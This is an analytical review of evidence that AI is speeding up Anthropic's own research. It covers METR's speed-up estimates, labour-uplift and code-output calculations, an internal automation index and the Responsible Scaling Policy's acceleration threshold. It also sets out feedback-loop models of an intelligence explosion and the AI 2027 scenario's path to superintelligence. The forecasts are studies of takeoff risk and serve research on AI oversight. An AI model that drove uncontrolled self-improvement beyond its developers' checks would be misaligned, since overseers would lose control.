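The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks. A model that fails only a few might be slightly or far more capable than its predecessor, depending on how hard those few are. So the data are compatible with a speed-up too small to notice and with one that nearly triples the pace.

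METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been more capable than their scores indicate, which would make the company's own trend look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so adding the rivals' scores would distort the comparison.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Estimates based on the AECI had already been rising. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 when it released a later Haiku model. The estimate rose to 1.9 with the newest internal models.

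### Why AI gets most of the credit

Larger training runs could have caused the acceleration only if training compute had started to grow faster. Compute that triples every year adds the same amount to the index each year, so the slope stays the same. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

How much of the acceleration came from AI is much less certain. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls the 80% a subjective estimate, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

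The interviews give some idea of how AI might have sped up progress. One researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because coding each one could take a day or two, and that staff now try far more of them with AI. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that one interviewee preferred an explanation that had nothing to do with AI, and that Anthropic redacted it.

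METR's conclusion about training compute also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, their company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

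If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

How much of the acceleration to credit to AI depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought more chips because agents had made experiments more worthwhile, then AI also helped cause the acceleration that came from those chips. But chips cost money and take time to make, so better agents alone could not sustain an acceleration that depends on adding more chips.

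### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labour

Researchers' work is only one input to AI progress, so Cotra argues that AI must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Her calculation has three steps.

The first concerns software. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by its compute multipliers, which are software improvements researchers have found that give the same capability for less computation. Suppose training compute and software efficiency each used to triple every year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If training compute still only triples, software has to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three triplings instead of one, so software must improve three times as fast. If software had supplied two thirds of past growth instead of half, it would need to improve only 2.5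 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step calculates the labour uplift from the increase in software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are similarly important, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

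The third step accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. In the past, hiring and increases in compute made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift today may need to be about 10, but she stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

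The result depends heavily on which METR estimate is the starting point. The table applies the first two steps to four of these estimates, assuming that software and training compute contributed equally to past growth.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift if AI caused all of it | Labour uplift if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
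| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 16 |

The square-root formula also lets labour replace experiments without limit. In the ten-day research cycle described earlier, the experiment ran for four days, so even instant human work would have made research only 2.5 times as fast. With that limit, no labour uplift could triple software progress. Cotra's calculation works only if faster researchers can also get more out of the same chips, for example by running smaller experiments or choosing them better.

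### What the staff report

In informal Slack emoji polls in October, Anthropic's employees put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. Cotra thinks this lines up surprisingly well with the 10 times she calculates. However, the match is weak confirmation, because her method gives anything from 1.3 to 23 times across METR's range, even before the third step. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

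The poll question and Cotra's calculation also concern different things. A programmer who gets a two-hour program in ten minutes is 12 times faster at that task, but no faster in meetings or when deciding what to build. Cotra's uplift applies to everything a researcher does, as if ten days passed at Anthropic for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar test for a fourfold uplift. The company would have to value its AI as much as having employees who worked four times as fast at everything without AI. Anthropic's employees had reported a median of 4 in a March survey, but the essay describes a true fourfold uplift as very unlikely.

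People report smaller gains in the value of their work than in its speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That month, METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

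### Eight times the code

Code output is less subjective than a survey. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original study of time horizons, analysed a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa estimates the uplift as

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at a half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helped with nothing but code.

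Kwa's formula lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, even instant coding would free only the half of researchers' time spent coding, and code output could at most double. Code output rose eightfold, so either the two kinds of work are less tightly linked or much of the new code is of little use. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about how far one kind of work can replace the other, and the uplift stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1.

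The bigger doubt is whether a line of code is still as valuable as it was. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they used AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Agents also make it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. If AI makes such code 20 times faster to write but the code is only a tenth as valuable, it adds far more to the line count than to research. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

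Kwa's data are evidence against AI having caused the acceleration from the start. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Kwa's formula gives uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 for the three quarters. Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to these uplifts gives overall speed-ups of 1.1 to 1.3, well below the 1.7 that METR's central figures imply for AI. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

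The spring figures would reach 1.7 only if AI had also made everything besides coding about 4.5 times faster. That would be surprising given how badly agents did at open-ended research. Code output may have risen steeply again after June, but those gains would have had little time to affect the models METR measured. Hiring, reasoning training or more computing power for experiments may therefore account for more of the acceleration than METR's 80% allows.

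### The automation index

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

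IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how employees did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, but none was fully autonomous.

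Using Claude as both investigator and rater is an obvious weakness, because the two models may share the same blind spots. If the rater consistently scored too high, the February figure would be inflated too, so the steep rise is better evidence than the level. The task list may also be biased towards AI, because Anthropic compiled it when agents were already writing most of the code. It may include many small jobs that exist only because agents made them easy.

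The index can be used to check claims of a tenfold uplift. Suppose its percentages were shares of the time the work used to take. If AI did its 26% instantly and the rest went at the old speed, researchers would be only 1.35 times as productive. A tenfold uplift would require the other 74% to go more than seven times faster. Nearly a tenth of the work may be below the level of collaboration, and if AI did not speed up that part, the other nine tenths would have to take almost no time.

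The index also doesn't measure how much each task matters. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon. Todd extrapolated from the index that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, but the tasks that most affect the next model may be the last to reach level 4.

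### One big model, or a late start

Some of the year's gain came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that if the model's unusual size explains that gain, progress could slow again as compute returns to trend. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards. But the internal models keep improving faster than the old trend after the jump, which makes that explanation hard to defend.

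A smaller jump combined with a smaller speedup remains plausible. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times the slope before it. METR's finding about training compute seems to count against a jump, but dprkay suspects that it rules out only a lasting change in how fast compute grows, not a single unusually large model.

nostalgebraist has an explanation that involves neither a jump nor agents. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024, so perhaps both companies got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training and Anthropic simply got it later. The change at Anthropic is visible on the public ECI, so it does not depend on the company's own tests.

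Late adoption of reasoning training at Anthropic fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it would explain why the speed-up is only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers. It also fits Kwa's code figures, which were still modest when the change began. METR, which has seen evidence that nostalgebraist has not, attributes the current pace mostly to AI. Future models could help to decide between the two explanations. Late adoption should give Anthropic a steady new pace, like OpenAI's, so a slope that kept getting steeper would suggest that AI was speeding up progress. A steady slope would be harder to interpret, because AI's growing help might only be making up for ideas that are harder to find.

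### Benchmarks and well-specified tasks

Anthropic chooses the tests in its own index, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that the company tunes its models to them. If the amount of tuning stayed constant, it would raise all the scores without changing how fast they rise. Tuning would create a false acceleration only if Anthropic did more of it after October 2025 than before, and the public evidence neither shows this nor rules it out.

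A more serious limitation is that METR's conclusion covers only the kind of task in the index, which is well specified and has results that someone can grade. Progress on these tasks may have doubled in speed while progress in research judgement did not. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later, the newest models were only borderline at designing evaluations. If judgement limits how fast Anthropic can improve its models, a doubling on the AECI overstates how much closer the company is to automating its research.

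### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, defines a worrying speed-up. Cotra sets out the two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be, or Anthropic must expect it to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than an acceleration in compute or other inputs.

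In August, Anthropic's public position was that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, as Benzinga (2026) reported. The private version of the same risk report expressed less certainty. Brinsa writes that it put the central estimate of the speedup at just under two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

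By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimates are close enough to two that either Anthropic or Cotra could be right. But the first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. The same progress would be less than 1.9 times the rate of a faster earlier period. Tadepalli's argument is relevant to the second condition, because chips for experiments are also an input that may have accelerated.

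*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacles that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR's staff looked or what they would have counted as a bottleneck.

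## Would the acceleration sustain itself? Models of the feedback loop

A company that has doubled its pace with the help of AI, as Anthropic probably has, might double it again or stay at the new speed. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which speeds up the search for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Most models of an intelligence explosion hold the number of chips fixed and compare the strength of these two effects.

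### A model with one number

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets from each chip, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The basic model links them by

S = E^r

Here r is the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to S, so new effort arrives at a rate of kS, where k is a constant. The effort accumulated so far is S^(1/r). It therefore grows at a proportional rate of kS / S^(1/r), and S grows r times as fast as that:

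growth rate of S = r × k × S^(1 − 1/r)

The exponent is positive if r is above 1, so growth speeds up as software improves, and negative if r is below 1, so growth slows down.

Comparing one doubling of S with the next shows why. The second doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the first, but the AI workforce is twice as large. At r = 1.5, the second doubling requires 1.59 times as much work, so it takes 0.79 times as long. At r = 1, it requires twice as much work and takes the same amount of time. At r = 0.7, it requires 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long.

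In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure that Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress.

| Time taken | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.6 months | 4.5 months | 65 months |
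| All ten doublings | 20 months | 45 months | 20 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into just under 22 months, and the equation has no solution after that. The model stops being realistic well before then, since the 23rd doubling would take less than a day, while training a leading model takes months. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. They add that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits.

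Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that it reaches infinity only if the time each round of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If every round instead took three months, and successive rounds multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency would be 1,024 times its starting level after a year and still accelerating, but it would be finite on every date.

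Even if r is below 1, replacing human researchers with a much larger AI workforce could make progress several times faster at first. The value of r determines whether the pace then keeps rising or fades.

### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. They also cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently doubled or tripled each year. If research effort had doubled every year since 2019, it would have had seven doublings, which gives an r of 1.35. If it had tripled every year, it would have had 11 doublings, and r would be 0.85. The staff figures are compatible with both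 cases, but the acceleration would sustain itself only in the first and would fade in the second.

The rate of software progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that software efficiency multiplies by 3, 3.5 or 10 each year. Their own calculation assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple, so the return to research is exactly 1. If efficiency grew tenfold instead, the return would be 2.1.

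*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives one of the main arguments that r is above 1. In the estimates Forethought collected, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed to that. Forethought settled on a halving time of six months for both, and concluded that software efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers working on it.

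Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, working for Epoch AI, later estimated r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using publication records to track the amount of research. Chan and colleagues report that the pair's central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 in one field, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third, so only the last excludes a loop that fades.

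Chan and colleagues average these central estimates and conclude that, if nothing else slows it, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Their calculation adds a parameter, λ, to the basic model to describe how the rate of discovery changes when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and the basic model assumes that λ is 1.

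The average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for λ is 1.40, so twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. That is surprisingly high, since researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, as Chan and colleagues point out. With their value of r but a λ of 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take 23 months instead of 17. With a λ of 0.5, it would take 44 months. An explosion would still happen in this model, but society would have much more time to notice it.

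Several other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better tools for agents, which would make them too low. And they measure how efficiently models can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models can be run. Nobody knows whether research effort has the same returns for both.

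### Millions of researchers at once

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. If one such run equals a researcher's day of work, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

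Putting this workforce into the equation gives absurd results. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low estimate of two million would be roughly a thousandfold increase. With a λ of 1.4, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting from today's pace and leaving out the initial jump. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report, thinks full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress did not keep accelerating afterwards. The gap between his estimate and the equation's result shows how far the calculation goes beyond anything researchers have observed.

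Skeptics doubt that huge numbers of agents would help much. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that people overrate what agents can achieve by working in parallel. Lambert (2026) agrees in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is improving itself and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem are a limited counterexample, because they could pursue many separate lines of argument without waiting for experiments, and a computer could check the proof.

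### Chips for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If experiments limit the pace of research, adding more AI researchers mostly means that more experiments wait for chips.

In the formula Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. Under this formula, if labour grows in proportion to S while experiment compute stays fixed, research effort grows only as S^0.55. The loop then accelerates only if 0.55 × r is greater than 1, which requires r to be above about 1.8. Only the highest of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates meets that condition.

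Labour may contribute even less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending indicates how much it contributes, so labour's exponent would be about a third and r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill consider a similar correction, which lowers all their central estimates below 1.

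However, better software can also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Suppose researchers can learn what they need from models of some fixed capability. When efficiency doubles, each model takes half as much computing to train, so the company can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments then grows in proportion to S, just as labour does, and the original condition that r be above 1 applies again.

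This reply fails if useful experiments have to be as large as a leading model, or some fixed fraction of its size, because each one would then use as many chips as before, however good the software is. Chan and colleagues say the limited data, from a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion under those conditions. It is unclear whether experiments do have to be that large. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and agents might learn to do it better. Agents that choose their experiments more carefully, as the best agents did in TasteVal, would also get more out of each chip.

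Companies will also keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also add economic loops to their model, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. In the full model, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up, and the acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade on its own, but economic loops that added 0.5 would keep the acceleration going. This acceleration would be slower than one driven by software alone, because factories and data centres take years to build.

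Money may also run short. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Some of any increase in revenue would then go towards maintaining the current pace.

### Innovations that work only at large scale

Some inventions, such as the transformer, help large models trained with a lot of computing power far more than small models trained with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest ones.

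This matters because the basic model keeps computing fixed, but past software progress may have depended on growth in computing. If progress at a fixed scale ran at the slower of the two rates, r would be less than half as large, and Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9 would become roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop adding to capability once they are good enough for the available computing. Progress would then halt until the company got more chips, no matter how many AI researchers it had.

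The slower rate probably understates what a determined effort could achieve, since leading companies have mostly been trying to improve their largest models. A workforce with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that work at the scale those chips allow. Today's scale is already enormous, so developers may not have found all the methods that work there.

### Training time and data

In the table's r = 1.5 column, the third doubling takes 2.8 months. A full training run can take three months or more, so the training schedule would begin to slow the loop within the first year. Developers could shorten the runs, because more efficient software reaches the same capability with less training, but they would lose some of the improvement a full-length run could bring.

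They could also keep improving an existing model. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement made after the main training, such as a better prompt or tool, often helped in a particular field as much as using more than five times the training compute. A fivefold gain equals 2.3 doublings of efficiency, without training a new model. Chan and colleagues consider both workarounds plausible but don't know how far either can go.

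Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human demonstrations may also be of little use to a model that already outperforms the people giving them. Reinforcement learning gets around this problem for verifiable tasks, which include parts of AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues point to an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Developers may be able to gain only once from filtering the text used in early training, but agents could help design new training exercises almost indefinitely. If those exercises mostly cover work that a program can score, however, the loop will improve agents' judgement more slowly than their programming skills.

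### Tasks that resist automation

Tasks that only people can do limit how much a partly automated company can speed up. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research labour would be ten times as productive and could not improve further. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three economists in which an intelligence explosion can still happen if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough. That model includes hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

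*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the basic model combines in S. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks, so getting better at a task it can already do counts as efficiency. In the model, AI can do every task up to some length, its time horizon, and none that are longer. Both kinds of progress have to be fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Efficiency can't make up for tasks that AI can't do, and on a fixed number of chips, an AI that can do everything won't speed up further unless it also becomes more efficient.

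Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably growing fast enough to sustain the acceleration, but efficiency is right at the threshold. He ran many simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them. That figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not a forecast in the usual sense. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, which better data on leading models could reduce.

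AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from code that agents can speed up and half from methods they can't improve. Even if agents eliminated the first half, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. To people inside a company, it could look just like the start of an explosion until the agents had no code left to speed up.

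An acceleration could sustain itself and still be narrow, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, than for abilities in general. The rest of the economy might change much more slowly, though advances in checkable fields could eventually spread.

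### How strong is the loop today?

The models based on r describe a future in which AI does all the research. To assess the present, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is about 1, as explained above. The second is the number of ECI points added by a 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency, which is about 6.5, judging by how scores rise with training compute. The third is how much extra research effort each ECI point brings, which has to be at least 15% for the product to exceed 1.

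At that rate, research effort would double with every 4.5-point rise in the ECI. With the ECI rising by 14 points a year, AI would have to double a company's total research effort about every four months.

The evidence so far suggests a weaker feedback loop. Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would mean that productivity rose only 9% with each ECI point.

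The threshold is only as certain as the growth rates used to calculate it. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate on their list, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But the 9% measures researchers' own productivity, and research also needs experiments. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points raises research effort by about 5% a point, which is below both thresholds.

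### Naam's estimate and Davidson's update

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He presents the estimate with a model from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues' group. He also argues that the real research tasks AI can automate are short, that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

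In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain the acceleration if each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. OpenAI's staff survey implies a labour uplift of 1.7. Spread over 16 ECI points, with a labour exponent of 0.55, that uplift raises research effort by 1.8% per point, which is within this range.

Naam published his estimate in September 2026, about six weeks before METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, went through the feedback loop again after that finding. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but considers an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely. He divides the loop into three stages:

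- **From higher ECI scores to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour, so Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
- **From more labour to more total research effort.** Labour roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of chips, which he takes to rule out the strongest versions of the compute objection. A shortage could still come later, and methods that work only at larger scales could still slow progress.
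- **From more research effort to higher ECI scores.** Some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of effort. He regards this stage as slightly stronger than before.

Davidson argues that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should revise their view of the third stage more, because faster progress must mean that at least one stage is stronger than they thought. That doesn't quite follow, because Anthropic may have received a one-time boost if it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests. Such a boost would be weak evidence about the returns to future research.

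Davidson's argument about the second stage also has a gap. He writes that labour has grown faster than before, while compute has not. METR established this for training compute, but Tadepalli's objection was that Anthropic may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments. If it did, the doubling shows that more labour and more chips together can speed up research, which even someone who thinks chips are the bottleneck would expect.

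### The assumptions that divide them

The biggest disagreement is about how much more productive AI has made researchers, and over what range of capability that gain occurred. The table shows the growth in research effort per ECI point for four estimates of labour uplift from earlier sections, with labour's exponent set to 0.55. The last column assumes that the whole gain came in the second half of the 16 points.

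| Labour uplift | Growth per point over 16 points | Growth per point over 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (OpenAI's staff survey) | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code) | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff in spring 2026) | 4.9% | 10% |
| 10 (Cotra's guess for Anthropic in autumn) | 8.2% | 17% |

Only the last figure reaches the 15% threshold, and it probably overstates the strength of the loop, because Anthropic's autumn models were more capable than Opus 4.8 and the gain should be spread over more points. The table still shows how Naam and Davidson can reach different conclusions from similar models. Someone who trusts the data on real tasks at OpenAI will end up near its top left, while someone who trusts METR's judgement about Anthropic, much of which rests on redacted evidence, will end up further down, and further right if most of the gain was recent. Kwa's figures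 suggest that it was, since code output per person more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

A second assumption is that the loop's present strength predicts its future strength. But labour uplift may rise faster as AI approaches full automation. If AI does its share of the work instantly, automating half the work doubles researchers' productivity, automating three quarters quadruples it, and automating seven eighths multiplies it by eight. Productivity doubles each time AI takes over half of the remaining work. If every such step took five ECI points, labour would grow by 15% a point, even though the first few steps would seem unremarkable. This is a good reason not to project a low average from the past two years into the future. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger.

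The steps might also get harder, since the last tasks to be automated are likely to be those whose results are hardest to check. And however fast labour grows, it has to produce more research from a limited number of chips. Davidson thinks the question "still could go either way", largely because compute may become a bottleneck, which puts him closer to Naam than he first appears.

That conclusion seems right on the present evidence. The published figures mostly put today's feedback loop below the threshold, but they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration once AI does nearly all the research. An r above 1 isn't enough to predict one either, because the result depends heavily on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

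AI companies could reduce the uncertainty with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of chips would do little to slow AI research. If it brought almost no extra progress, even millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for their experiments to finish.

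## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Most models of the feedback loop begin when AI already does all the research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published forecast of how a company might reach that point and what would happen next. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts four times, first towards later dates and then back towards 2027.

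### From coding agents to superintelligence

OpenBrain trains its agents to be especially good at AI research. In early 2026 the agents speed up algorithmic progress by 50%, so OpenBrain's researchers achieve in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

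Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long each later step would take if humans did all the research, then divide that time by how much AI speeds up the research. The last column of the table assumes that the speed-up rises exponentially from each milestone to the next.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Time to next milestone, people only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
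|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

In the scenario, AI does 118 years of human research in just over ten months. Most of that depends on the largest speed-ups, which are also the most speculative. If the speed-up rose to 25-fold and stayed there, the same research would take about five years. The forecast's 80% interval for the last 95 years of research runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

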